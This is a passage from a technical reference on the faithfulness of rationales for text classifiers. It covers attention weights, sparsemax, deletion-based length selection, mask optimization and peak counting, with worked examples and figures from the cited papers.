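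However, the substitute weights did worse than the original ones when Wiegreffe and Pinter gave each set to a simpler network that reads every word in isolation. On IMDB, the network reached an F1 of .905 with the original weights, .863 with equal weights for all words, and .700 with the substitutes. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that trained attention captures something real about which words matter, and that it can provide one explanation of a decision but not the definitive one.

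Jain and Wallace suggested "hard, sparse attention", like that in select-then-predict models, as a possible remedy. Sparsemax sets some attention weights to exactly zero, but those weights usually apply to the encoder's vectors rather than to the inputs. Meister and colleagues tested whether this sparsity still helps.

### What a zero weight removes

Suppose a classifier reads "not very good", and each word enters as a single number for how positive it is. The encoder gives each position its own number plus half of the other two, and sparsemax then puts all the weight on the last position:

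| Word | Word's number | Encoder's value | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | −6 | −6 + 0 + 1 = −5 | 0 |
| very | 0 | 0 − 3 + 1 = −2 | 0 |
| good | 2 | 2 − 3 + 0 = −1 | 1 |

The weighted sum is −1, so the classifier predicts "negative", and the rationale is "good". If someone deletes "not", the value at "good" rises to 2 and the prediction becomes positive. The prediction depended on "not", even though its position had a weight of zero, because "not" lowered the encoder's value at "good".

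A real encoder works with long vectors and learns how to mix them. In a BiLSTM or a transformer, every vector can carry information from every word. Jain and Wallace found evidence that this mixing weakens the agreement between attention and gradients. When they replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, agreement rose to between .65 and .69 on SST, IMDB and 20News.

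An encoder can also move information to the positions that receive attention. Meister and colleagues repeated the search for substitute attention in a BiLSTM. Accuracy on IMDB fell from .90 to .76 when they forced attention elsewhere and kept the rest of the model fixed, but it stayed at .90 when they retrained the whole model with attention that differed just as much. They infer that the retrained encoder had probably redistributed the information among its vectors.

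### How many words influence each vector

Meister and colleagues trained BiLSTMs and small two-layer transformers on IMDB, 20News and SST. To measure the mixing, they used gradients to calculate how strongly each word influences a given encoder vector, and rescaled the results to add up to 1. They then divided the entropy of these shares by its maximum, which gives 1 if all words influence the vector equally and 0 if only one does. In "not very good", the words' shares for the encoder vector at "good" are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, so the normalized entropy is 0.95, although attention uses only that position.

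The averages for the trained models were:

| Model | IMDB | 20News | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, softmax | .71 | .75 | .93 |
| BiLSTM, sparsemax | .72 | .68 | .91 |
| Transformer, softmax | .76 | .48 | .73 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | .72 | .46 | .63 |

An entropy of H in a text of n words corresponds to about n^H equally influential words. For the BiLSTM with sparsemax, that is roughly 15 of the 19 words in an average SST snippet and 42 of the 179 in an average IMDB review. Meister and colleagues used Jain and Wallace's version of IMDB, which has shorter reviews than Treviso and Martins' version. Even the lowest entropy, .46 on 20News, corresponds to about nine words. A rationale of three positions could therefore depend on far more than three words.

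A word can be important to the vector at its position even when the entropy is high. In the three-word example, "good" has twice the influence of either other word on the value at its position, and the entropy is still .95. The displayed word may often be the most influential one, with many others contributing a little.

Meister and colleagues suggest that sparse attention may encourage the encoder to mix words more. Their figures offer little support for this, since entropy was lower with sparsemax than with softmax in five of the six comparisons and only .01 higher in the sixth.

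### A sign that contradicts the text

Even if every vector mixes many words, the prediction might depend on only a few, so Meister and colleagues also measured the entropy of each word's importance for the final prediction. They varied the sparsity of attention with sparsegen, a version of sparsemax with an adjustable parameter λ. Entropy was high at every setting, so predictions depended on many words even when attention was sparse.

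They also make a stronger claim, that importance becomes more spread out as attention becomes sparser. In support, they print these correlations between λ and the entropy of word importance:

| Model | IMDB | 20News | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | −.935 | −.675 | −.866 |
| Transformer | −.830 | −.409 | −.810 |

These numbers imply the opposite. A larger λ makes attention sparser, both by the paper's definition and by the mathematics of sparsegen. A negative correlation therefore means that as attention becomes sparser, entropy falls and importance becomes more concentrated.

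The rest of the paper does not resolve the contradiction. It defines entropy in the usual direction, with 1 for equal influence, and the appendix contains no entropy figures for different values of λ. Meister and colleagues' version in the conference proceedings has the same table and sentence, and repeats that a larger λ encourages more sparsity. The table may use a reversed scale for λ, in which case the sentence is right, or the sentence may have the sign wrong. Sparsemax mostly lowered the entropies of the encoder vectors, which fits the second explanation slightly better, but those entropies measure something different.

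The paper therefore does not establish that sparse attention spreads importance over more words. If the table is correct as printed, sparser attention concentrates importance to some degree. The size of the effect is unknown, because a rank correlation of −.935 shows only that entropy nearly always fell as λ rose, perhaps by very little. The weaker claim that many words remain influential under sparse attention doesn't depend on the sign of the correlation.

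### Agreement with the importance scores

Meister and colleagues also repeated Jain and Wallace's comparison of attention with word importance. On IMDB, agreement fell as λ rose, and they take this as a sign that sparsity may make attention less faithful. They show this trend only for IMDB. Their comparison of softmax and sparsemax covers all three datasets, and the results are mixed:

| Model | IMDB gradient | IMDB leave-one-out | 20News gradient | 20News leave-one-out | SST gradient | SST leave-one-out |
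|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, softmax | .36 | .31 | .24 | .17 | .25 | .35 |
| BiLSTM, sparsemax | .31 | .25 | .25 | .23 | .45 | .34 |
| Transformer, softmax | .67 | .20 | .54 | .05 | .72 | .33 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | .44 | .21 | .47 | .14 | .67 | .30 |

Sparsemax agreed less with word importance in seven of the twelve comparisons and more in five. The largest decrease was .23, for the transformer on IMDB, and the largest increase was .20, for the BiLSTM on SST.

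Some of the loss on IMDB could come from the way Kendall's tau handles ties. Meister and colleagues used a version called tau-b:

tau-b = (C − D) / √(A × B)

C is the number of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. A is the number of pairs with different attention weights, and B is the number with different importance scores. Words with zero attention all tie with one another, which lowers A, but their importance scores usually differ. When they do, tau-b is below 1 even if attention keeps exactly the most important words in the right order.

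Treviso and Martins found that sparsemax keeps an average of 13 words per review on IMDB. If it keeps 13 words of a 179-word review, only 2,236 of the 15,931 word pairs include a kept word. The other pairs are tied at zero weight, so tau-b cannot exceed √(2,236/15,931), or about .37. If it keeps 3 words of a 19-word snippet, the limit is about .55. Softmax weights rarely tie, so their limit is close to 1. Sparser attention lowers the limit, especially for long texts, and IMDB has the longest texts of the three datasets. Meister and colleagues do not report how many words their models kept, so it is unclear how much of the decline this limit explains.

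The ties had the opposite effect when Meister and colleagues compared attention with the importance of the encoder's vectors instead of the words. For the BiLSTM, agreement rose from .49–.80 with softmax to .97–.99 with sparsemax. They conclude that sparse attention may identify the influential vectors, even if it does not identify the influential words. The BiLSTM's high agreement is nearly automatic, because a vector with zero weight adds nothing to the weighted sum, so its importance is also zero and the ties in the two lists match. The transformer's agreement under leave-one-out was only .15 to .25, which the paper does not explain.

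### Whether the importance scores are a fair test

Both sides of the dispute accept that neither gradients nor leave-one-out gives the ground truth about which words a model used. In the three-word example, gradients rank "good" first and the other two words equal. Leave-one-out gives a different ranking. Deleting "not" changes the output by 3, deleting "good" changes it by 2 if attention moves to "very", and deleting "very" doesn't change it. The attention weights therefore agree perfectly with the gradient ranking (tau-b = 1) but have no rank correlation with leave-one-out (tau-b = 0).

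In Jain and Wallace's experiments, the two measures usually agreed with each other considerably better than either did with BiLSTM attention, which makes it harder to blame the low agreement on the measures alone. But Jain and Wallace also acknowledge that the many irrelevant words in a text may add noise, and that attention might agree well with importance for only the top k words, though they found it difficult to choose k. With sparse attention, k could be the number of words in each text that receive nonzero attention, and a researcher could check how many of those words are also among the k most important. This would avoid the problem with ties, but Meister and colleagues did not try it.

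The choice of datasets is another weakness. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention can't be expected to explain a prediction if the model doesn't need it. They trained classifiers with equal attention weights on all words and found that F1 fell only from .942 to .934 on 20News and from .831 to .822 on SST. They therefore rejected 20News as a test case and called SST borderline. The drop on IMDB was somewhat larger, from .902 to .879. This makes IMDB the most suitable of Meister and colleagues' three datasets for testing attention, but it is also where ties can distort the results most.

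*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that the dispute mostly concerned simple BiLSTM classifiers with a single attention component. Treviso and Martins used the same kind of classifier, so the objection applies directly to their rationales. The objection does not contradict the communication success rates they report, because those measure plausibility. A reader may recover most predictions because the displayed words usually go with the predicted label, even if other words also influenced the decision. But a reader who saw only "good" from "not very good" would guess wrong.

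### Closing the leak

Select-then-predict models prevent this hidden influence within the predictor. If a mask removes "not" and "very", the value at "good" is 2, and the predictor outputs "positive". But the selector still reads "not", and its choice of other words could pass that information to the predictor. The rationale would then show which words the predictor used but not why the selector chose them.

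Another option is to keep attention but use an encoder that processes each word separately. With sparsemax, deleting the words with zero attention weight would then leave the output unchanged.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's results, obtained with softmax, give an idea of how much accuracy is lost when a network reads each word in isolation. Their network of this kind, with attention weights it learned itself, had an F1 of .888 on IMDB and .817 on SST, compared with .902 and .831 for the BiLSTM. The loss was larger in identifying diabetes patients from hospital discharge summaries (.699 against .775). Such a network also cannot tell which word a "not" applies to. None of the three papers tests this kind of encoder with sparsemax.

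### Tasks with a known relevant segment

*On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2022) avoids the need for importance scores by using constructed tasks in which it is known what the model should attend to. Each input has nine segments, one that determines the label and eight that are background. A scoring network gives each segment a score, attention turns the scores into weights, and a second network classifies the weighted average. During training, the model receives the labels but no information about which segment matters.

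Pandey and colleagues then measured how often the relevant segment had the highest score. One dataset consisted of mosaics of nine small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, and the other of artificial points in two dimensions. The model averaged either the raw segments or features that the scoring network had computed from each one. The figures are percentages of test inputs:

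| Data | What the model averages | Softmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo mosaics | raw segments | 79.77 | 91.43 |
| Photo mosaics | computed features | 86.21 | 85.54 |
| Artificial points | raw segments | 77.80 | 77.08 |
| Artificial points | computed features | 86.95 | 87.17 |

Sparsemax was almost 12 points better than softmax in one of the four settings and within a point of it in the other three. Label accuracy was between 94% and 100% in all four, so accuracy alone would not have shown the difference.

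It is also uncertain whether sparsity caused the gain. On the photo mosaics, a penalty that made softmax attention more concentrated did not help the model find the relevant photograph. Spherical softmax divides the square of each score by the sum of the squares. With this function and computed features, the model was right 91.34% of the time on the mosaics, although it spread its attention over as many segments as it did with softmax.

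None of this data is text, and the scoring network processes each segment separately, so the mixing that Meister and colleagues describe cannot occur. The study therefore suggests that sparsemax can sometimes help a model attend to the right place when each position contains only its own information. Since every input has exactly one relevant segment, the study does not test whether sparsemax keeps the right number of segments.

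Pandey and colleagues also show that a model can attend to the wrong segments even without mixing. In an artificial task with three categories, a trained model labeled every input correctly but gave the relevant segment the highest score only about 67% of the time. Its scoring network ranked the relevant segments of two categories above the background but often ranked those of the third below it. The second network could still identify the third category because inputs from that category produced different weighted averages. A sentiment classifier could work in a similar way, attending to praise when there is any and labeling everything else negative. The rationales for its negative predictions would then consist of words that express no opinion.

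## Setting each rationale's length by deleting words

Deleting a word tests its effect on the whole classifier. In the invented text "not very good", the position of "not" had an attention weight of zero, but deleting the word reversed the prediction. Chrysostomou and Aletras use deletion to decide how many words each rationale should contain. Their method works on an already trained classifier, doesn't require sparse attention, and accepts any way of ranking the words.

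### Masking more and more words

To mask a word is to replace it with a neutral symbol, so that the classifier can't read it. For each text, the method works as follows:

1. Score the words by importance and rank them.
2. Run the classifier on the full text and record the probability of every category.
3. Mask the top word and run the classifier again, then mask the top two, and so on up to a ceiling of N words.
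4. Measure how far each of these outputs lies from the output for the full text.
5. Find the number of masked words that changed the output most. Those words are the rationale.

Chrysostomou and Aletras tried four ways of measuring the change and mainly used the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P is the list of category probabilities for the full text, Q the list for the masked text and M the average of the two, then

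divergence = ½ × KL(P, M) + ½ × KL(Q, M)

where KL(P, M) adds up P(c) × log(P(c)/M(c)) over the categories c. The divergence is zero when the two outputs are identical and grows as they move apart. With only two categories, the largest divergence usually coincides with the largest fall in the probability of the predicted category.

The two film reviews from the start of this reference show how the length can vary. The probabilities are again invented:

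| Words masked | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The cast is wonderful…", p(positive) | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| "A dreadful film…", p(negative) | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

The rationale for the positive review has five words, and the one for the negative review has only "dreadful". A three-word limit would again remove "jokes" and "land" from the positive review's rationale.

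Tiny differences can decide the rationale's length. If masking three words of the negative review gave 0.39 instead of 0.41, the rationale would grow from one word to three, although the two extra words hardly affect the output. Chrysostomou and Aletras tried a version that stops early once the change levels off, but it performed poorly on long texts because it stopped before finding all the necessary words.

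### The cost in model calls

The method must run the classifier again for each length it tries. For a 305-word passage with a ceiling of 20%, this takes about 61 runs for each way of ranking the words. Sparse attention determines the number of words in the same run as the prediction, and a rule that counts peaks in the importance scores would not need the extra runs either.

Chrysostomou and Aletras reduce the computation by masking 2% of the text at a time, so a maximum of 20% takes ten runs regardless of the text's length. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, this cut the average time per text from 3.07 to 0.51 seconds. It doesn't speed up processing of short review snippets, since 2% of 18 words is less than one word.

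Larger deletion steps are meant to save time, but they can also change a rationale's length and measured quality. On Evidence Inference, a dataset of medical abstracts, the average rationale grew from 6.5% of the text with single-word steps to 7.3% with 2% steps and 8.3% with 5% steps. When the rationale had to be one unbroken passage, moving from single-word to 5% steps raised its sufficiency score from .68 to .84 but lowered comprehensiveness from .70 to .62.

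### Scores relative to a blank text

Like Carton and colleagues, Chrysostomou and Aletras correct sufficiency and comprehensiveness for the classifier's default answer, which they measure on a blank text with zeros in place of all the word vectors. They first reverse the sufficiency score, so that higher is better:

S(r) = 1 − max(0, p(full text) − p(r alone))

Then

normalized sufficiency = [S(rationale) − S(blank)] / [1 − S(blank)]

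normalized comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full text) − p(text without rationale)) / [1 − S(blank)]

As before, p is the probability the classifier gives to the category it predicted for the full text. The denominator is how much p falls when the full text is replaced with a blank one. Normalized comprehensiveness is the share of this fall that removing the rationale causes, and normalized sufficiency is the share that keeping only the rationale prevents.

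Suppose the classifier gives the positive film review a probability of 0.95 and a blank text 0.45, a difference of 0.50. The three-word rationale gets 0.93 on its own, so its normalized sufficiency is (0.93 − 0.45)/0.50 = 0.96. Removing those three words from the review lowers the probability to 0.70, so the rationale's normalized comprehensiveness is (0.95 − 0.70)/0.50 = 0.50. The five-word rationale has a sufficiency of 0.98 and a comprehensiveness of 0.86. Normalizing makes scores easier to compare across datasets and classifiers, but it doesn't remove the advantage of longer rationales.

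### What changes when only the length varies

The experiments covered four datasets. The classifiers were transformers: BERT, the closely related RoBERTa, and SciBERT, a version trained on scientific text.

| Dataset | Task | Categories | Average words | Classifier | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | sentiment of film-review snippets | 2 | 18 | BERT | 20% |
| AG | topic of news articles | 4 | 36 | BERT | 20% |
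| MultiRC | whether an answer to a question about a passage is true | 2 | 305 | RoBERTa | 20% |
| Evidence Inference | effect of a treatment reported in a trial abstract | 3 | 363 | SciBERT | 10% |

The fixed-size rationales always used the full ceiling. Chrysostomou and Aletras ranked the words in six ways, including attention weights, several measures based on gradients, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behavior on altered copies of the text. The next table gives the normalized scores for rationales made of separate words, in each case with the ranking method that scored best:

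| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, fixed length | Comprehensiveness, length set per text | Sufficiency, fixed length | Sufficiency, length set per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | .54 | .52 | .68 | .61 |
| MultiRC | .42 | .46 | .12 | .11 |
| AG | .28 | .27 | .37 | .30 |
| Evidence Inference | .80 | .82 | .43 | .37 |

Setting the length separately for each text raised comprehensiveness slightly on the two datasets with long texts and lowered it slightly on the two with short ones. Sufficiency fell on all four, which Chrysostomou and Aletras attribute to shorter rationales. The average length dropped from 20% of the text to about 16% on SST and AG and 15% on MultiRC, and from 10% to about 7% on Evidence Inference. The reduction is less than one word for an SST snippet and about 15 words for a MultiRC passage, so a MultiRC reader would have a quarter less to read for a small loss of sufficiency.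 But the sufficiency scores on MultiRC were very low to begin with, and neither the fixed-length nor the variable-length rationales came close to reproducing the prediction on their own.

The results are also mixed across the six ranking methods. Comprehensiveness rose in 9 of the 24 comparisons, fell in 8, and was unchanged in 7 when the ratio was rounded to one decimal place.

On these datasets, choosing the ranking method separately for each text made a larger difference than choosing the length. With the length fixed, choosing the method for each text raised comprehensiveness from .42 to .59 on MultiRC and from .28 to .41 on AG. The gains were smaller on SST (.54 to .57) and Evidence Inference (.80 to .84). Letting the length vary too added .03 on MultiRC and .02 on Evidence Inference, but lowered comprehensiveness by .02 on both SST and AG.

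### Unbroken passages

A rationale can also be a single unbroken passage. Here the method masks the highest-scoring passage of one word, then the highest-scoring passage of two words, and so on. Setting the length for each text helped somewhat more than it did with separate words:

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, fixed length | Comprehensiveness, length set per text | Sufficiency, fixed length | Sufficiency, length set per text |
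|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | .46 | .47 | .71 | .63 |
| MultiRC | .47 | .54 | .07 | .06 |
| AG | .17 | .19 | .41 | .33 |
| Evidence Inference | .55 | .62 | .85 | .78 |

Comprehensiveness rose in 16 of the 24 comparisons between ranking methods and fell in only 2. Chrysostomou and Aletras suggest that a rationale longer than necessary may contain irrelevant words that harm its comprehensiveness. For passages, a simpler reason may be that a short passage can include an important word that the best longer passage misses. The top three words always include the top word, but the best three-word passage may not. If seven words in a row score 5, 0, 0, 0, 3, 3 and 3, the best single word is the first, while the best three-word passage is the last three. Trying several lengths therefore also means trying several places in the text.

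Jain and colleagues had found the reverse for unbroken passages, but they measured how well a new classifier could predict the label from the passages alone. That is closer to measuring sufficiency, which also fell here.

### Selecting by the score that judges the result

The method chooses the rationale length at which deleting the words changes the classifier's output most, which is also the change that comprehensiveness measures. The fixed length is one of the candidates, so the selected length should nearly always score at least as well. A gain in comprehensiveness is therefore weak evidence that the method found the right number of words. The same applies to choosing the ranking method, because the best of six options on a given score will score at least as high as any single one.

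Sufficiency provides a more independent check, since the method does not use it for selection. Choosing the ranking method for each text at a fixed length lowered sufficiency from .68 to .63 on SST, from .12 to .09 on MultiRC and from .43 to .38 on Evidence Inference, and raised it only on AG. Shorter rationales can't explain these losses, because the number of words stayed the same. However, the comparison is a hard one for the method, because the baseline is whichever single ranking had the highest score on each dataset.

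Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, defend optimizing an evaluation score directly. If researchers believe that a score measures the quality of an explanation, Zhou and Shah argue, it makes sense to search for the explanation with the best score. One worry is Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop being useful once it becomes a target. The search might exploit quirks of the classifier and pick words that change its output without being good reasons for it.

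To test this, Zhou and Shah searched for the word ranking that maximized comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, both averaged over all possible lengths. They used the original version of sufficiency, in which lower is better. The search builds the ranking one word at a time and keeps the 100 best partial rankings at each step. On SST, it reached a comprehensiveness of .740 and a sufficiency of .020, compared with .682 and .033 for LIME, the best of the five existing methods. It also did well on average on scores it had not optimized and was competitive in tests with known correct answers. They found no strong evidence that it exploited the classifier.

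These results make it less likely that optimizing for comprehensiveness produces nonsense. They also suggest that the loss of sufficiency is avoidable, since both scores improved when the search aimed at both. But Zhou and Shah average over every length from zero words to the whole text, so their study doesn't test whether the same approach can find the right number of words.

### Lengths that follow the ceiling

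Varying the length in this design can only shorten a rationale, so a text that needs more words than the ceiling allows gets no more than it would under top-k. Longer rationales usually score better, which biases the comparison against the variable rationales, but the selection rule biases it in their favor on comprehensiveness. Comparing them with fixed rationales of the same average length, such as 15% on MultiRC, would remove the difference in length, but Chrysostomou and Aletras do not report this comparison.

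They did repeat the experiment with the ceiling doubled. The variable rationales were again more comprehensive than the fixed ones. The average lengths, as percentages of the text, were:

| Dataset | Ceiling | Average length | Doubled ceiling | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 20 | about 16 | 40 | 30.0 |
| AG | 20 | 15.8 | 40 | 33.2 |
| MultiRC | 20 | 15.0 | 40 | 29.3 |
| Evidence Inference | 10 | 7.5 | 20 | 14.7 |

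With the higher ceiling, the rationales became about twice as long. If the method had measured how much evidence each text contained, raising the ceiling would have lengthened only the rationales that the old one had cut short. Chrysostomou and Aletras report that most rationales for the two datasets of long texts were already below the ceiling. Masking more words must often have changed the output further, so the method selected a larger number once it could. The length varies from text to text, but the designer's ceiling largely determines the average, much as the scale of the scores does with sparsemax.

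One printed example shows why the ceiling matters. For the snippet "It's just incredibly dull", the fixed-size rationale was "incredibly" and the variable one was "incredibly dull". The variable rationale is clearly better, but its ceiling was 40%, while the fixed one's was 20%. Top-k with a 40% ceiling could also have included a second word.

Another example makes a better case for shorter rationales. In one abstract, a treatment gave significantly better results than another at three and six months, but there was no difference at 12 months. The question was about 12 months, and the classifier wrongly predicted a significant increase. The fixed-size rationale included the sentence with the correct answer. The shorter one stopped before it and showed only the passage about better results, which gives a reader a plausible explanation for the mistake. Both rationales scored perfectly on both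 measures, so the measures did not distinguish them.

### Why comprehensiveness sometimes fell

On SST, when rationales were made of separate words, comprehensiveness fell below its fixed-length value for five of the six ranking methods, in two cases by about a fifth. It could never have fallen if the method had selected lengths by exactly the quantity that comprehensiveness measures and the fixed length had always been a candidate.

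One possible cause is that the Jensen-Shannon divergence depends on the probabilities of all the categories, while comprehensiveness depends only on that of the predicted one. Suppose a classifier gives a news article a probability of 0.90 for sport and splits the rest evenly among three other topics. Masking three words changes the output to 0.30 for sport and 0.70 for business. Masking seven words changes it to 0.28 for sport and 0.24 for each of the others. The divergences are 0.29 and 0.22, so the method sets the rationale's length at three words, although masking seven lowers the probability of sport slightly more.

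This could account for some losses on AG, which has four categories. On SST, which has only two, the divergence and the fall in probability lead to the same length unless masking words makes the classifier more confident. Chrysostomou and Aletras also tried selecting directly by the fall in the predicted category's probability, which should have given comprehensiveness at least as high as the divergence gave. The appendix reports an average of .64 for the divergence and gives both .63 and .64 for the direct version, so the choice of measure seems to explain little.

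Another possible cause is that the search stops one word early. Chrysostomou and Aletras write the lengths to be tried as "range(1, N)", which in Python stops at N − 1, although they also describe the search as continuing until k = N. If the code does stop early, an SST snippet with a ceiling of four words could have a rationale of at most three. The same error would hardly matter for a MultiRC passage with a ceiling of 61 words. This would fit the pattern of losses on short texts and gains on long ones, but confirming it would require checking the code.

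### Optimizing a mask for both scores

Brinner and Zarrieß (2023), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, also explain a classifier that someone has already trained, but do not rank the words first. Their method, MaRC, gives every word a mask value between 0 and 1. It then blends the word's vector with that of a padding symbol, which the classifier has learned to ignore:

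masked word = mask value × word + (1 − mask value) × padding

A complementary text does the opposite, fading out the words that the mask keeps. MaRC adjusts the mask by gradients to minimize

−log p(category | masked text) + log p(category | complementary text) + (average mask value)² − 1.2 × (average of log σ)

The first term rewards sufficiency and the second comprehensiveness. The third favors short rationales, and the fourth favors connected ones. Each word i has a weight w(i) and a width σ(i), and the mask value at position j is

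sigmoid(sum over all i of w(i) × exp(−(distance from i to j)² / σ(i)))

where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A word with a weight of 2 and a width of 2 adds 2 to the sum at its own position, 1.21 at each neighboring word and 0.27 two words away. With a width of 0.5, it would add only 0.27 at each neighboring word. Large widths therefore bring whole phrases into the rationale. Brinner and Zarrieß argue that a rationale needs this context, because a reader who sees only "good" can't tell whether "not" came before it.

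No term in this formula fixes the number of words, so it can differ between texts. But the mask values are continuous, so someone still has to decide which words count as selected. In an experiment on film reviews, Brinner and Zarrieß trained a small model that used the share of words scoring above 0.1 to predict what share of the review to show. They fitted it to rationales that people had marked in other reviews, so how the length varied depended on those human marks.

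MaRC's rationales overlapped with the human ones more than six other kinds of explanation did, with a word-level F1 of .473 against at most .436 for the others. Its faithfulness scores were good but not the best. Shapley value sampling, which adds words in random orders and records how the output changes, scored .728 on comprehensiveness, against .518 for MaRC. Brinner and Zarrieß call this unsurprising because the method works so much like the score itself. The same could be said of their own objective and of the selection rule of Chrysostomou and Aletras. When Brinner and Zarrieß removed the term for the complementary text from their objective, MaRC's comprehensiveness fell to .304.

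The optimization runs the classifier hundreds of times and calculates a gradient each time. Processing one film review can take two to three minutes, which is too slow for an explanation that has to appear along with the decision.

### Rationales for human rights cases

In *Legal experts disagree with rationale extraction techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) compared both methods on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The classifier, based on a version of BERT trained on legal text, predicted whether the Court had found a violation. It reached an F1 of .77 on a dataset split evenly between cases with and without violations.

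They changed the method of Chrysostomou and Aletras considerably to suit long legal documents:

- It returned many passages per document instead of one rationale, since a single short passage can't justify a legal outcome.
- It selected only unbroken passages, each at least five tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word) and at most 2.5% of the document.
- For each length, it kept the passages that scored above the average for that length, after merging overlapping ones.

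It still chose among ranking methods by the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The results therefore apply to an adaptation and are not a direct test of the original. The normalized scores were:

| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | .25 | .45 |
| LIME | .31 | .46 |
| Attention scaled by its gradients | .31 | .53 |
| Chrysostomou and Aletras, adapted | .28 | .62 |
| MaRC | .61 | .78 |

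The adapted method again did better on comprehensiveness, the score it selects by, than on sufficiency, which it does not use. Its comprehensiveness was well above that of random scores, but its sufficiency was almost the same as theirs, and LIME alone would have done slightly better. Masking the adapted method's rationales lowered the classifier's F1 from .77 to .52, compared with .54 for masking randomly scored passages and .44 for masking MaRC's rationales.

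MaRC scored highest on both measures, and its objective rewards both. Longer rationales probably don't explain its lead. Across the test cases, it returned an average of 29 passages of about 18 tokens per case (roughly 520 tokens in total), while the adapted method returned 45 of about 13 (roughly 570).

Namazov and colleagues then gave two legal experts ten cases that neither knew. Five concerned the right to a fair trial and five the right to respect for private and family life. The first expert read the facts of each case and marked the passages that supported finding a violation. The second judged the rationales from the first expert and from the two methods, seeing only the selected passages. For each case, the second expert decided whether the passages together supported finding a violation and whether they were enough to conclude that one had occurred.

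The adapted method's rationales failed on both counts in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's failed in seven, mainly because many passages were fragments. Some had nouns but no verb, such as "non-enforcement (section 74)". Others had no subject, such as "stated that, based", or were stray dates and case numbers. Sometimes a passage stopped just before the key legal fact. The expert described the adapted method's rationale for one case as "Random words, rationales do not make any sense at all."

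The other expert marked fewer, longer passages, usually whole paragraphs or substantial uninterrupted parts of them, which preserved the order of events. For the ten cases, the human rationales came to 91 passages with 3,959 tokens, an average of about 44 tokens each. MaRC's came to 168 passages with 5,183 tokens, an average of about 31. Namazov and colleagues found the human rationales far more sufficient, although they contained fewer words. MaRC therefore selected enough words but divided them among too many pieces and cut the pieces in the wrong places.

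The sample is only ten cases, which Namazov and colleagues attribute to the cost of expert time. The difference between nine failures and seven could easily be due to chance, so the study doesn't establish that the expert preferred MaRC. The verdicts also come from one person, and another lawyer might have judged some of the cases differently. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, T.y.s.s and colleagues collected rationales from two experts in human rights law for cases from the same court and found only weak agreement between them.

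The poor verdicts are less likely to be one person's opinion because several legal experts also judged the methods poorly in an earlier round of the study. They labeled individual passages from five other cases, and a majority vote decided each label. Only 8 of 170 passages from the adapted method and 13 of 159 from MaRC were labeled as supporting the outcome. Agreement between the experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was .53 for the adapted method and .73 for MaRC.

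Namazov and colleagues conclude that the classifier's reasons for predicting a violation differ substantially from those of legal experts. The expert verdicts alone can't establish this, because they measure plausibility. A lawyer may reject a rationale because the classifier relied on poor grounds or because the method misreported what it relied on. Misreporting is a serious possibility for the adapted method, whose passages were hardly better than random ones at reproducing the prediction. MaRC's passages reproduced it much better, so it is more likely that the classifier did respond to fragments a lawyer would find meaningless.

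## Counting peaks in the importance scores

The deletion method of Chrysostomou and Aletras runs the classifier again for every length it tries. A cheaper option is to read the number of words off the importance scores themselves. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, treat the scores of a sentence as a curve that runs from the first word to the last, and count its peaks. They borrowed the idea from event detection in time series. A word is a peak, and enters the rationale, if it meets two conditions:

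1. Its score is higher than that of the word before it and that of the word after it.
2. Its score is higher than the average score in the sentence.

Like top-k, the rule works with any scoring method.

### Peaks in a seven-word phrase

Suppose a classifier labels the phrase "A truly wonderful cast and catchy songs" positive, and a scoring method gives these scores:

| A | truly | wonderful | cast | and | catchy | songs |
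|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

The average score is 0.99, and the peaks are "wonderful" and "catchy". "Truly" and "cast" both score higher than "catchy", but they aren't peaks because each is next to "wonderful", which scores higher. Top-2 would return "wonderful" and "truly", and top-3 would add "cast", so both would leave out "catchy", the word that describes the songs.

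If these were attention scores, the sparsemax threshold would be 1.3, and the support would be the same three words that top-3 returns. Sparsemax would keep those words in any order, but the peak rule depends on word order. In the order 0.1, 1.5, 0.2, 2.0, 0.5, 1.4, 1.2, the same scores would have three peaks instead of two. An advantage of the peak rule is that it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten would leave the peaks where they are, but would reduce the sparsemax support to "wonderful" alone.

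The rule treats neighboring words with high scores as one signal and uses the highest-scoring word to represent them. In one example from Kamp and colleagues, the rule selects two words that top-k misses, because their scores are modest but higher than those of the words around them. But neighboring words can also contribute different meanings, as in "not good", and the rule can select only one of the two. Since two adjacent words cannot both be peaks, the rule also cannot return a whole phrase or much more than half of a text.

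### Agreement@k and sentence length

Kamp and colleagues judge a selection by whether other scoring methods, or people, would select the same words. Their measure, agreement@k, has two steps:

relevance of a word = share of the compared methods that selected it

agreement@k = (sum of all relevances) / (number of words that at least one method selected)

If one method selects "wonderful" and "catchy" and another selects "wonderful" and "truly", the relevances are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and agreement is 2/3. The calculation excludes words that neither method selected, so two methods don't score higher for leaving out the same filler words.

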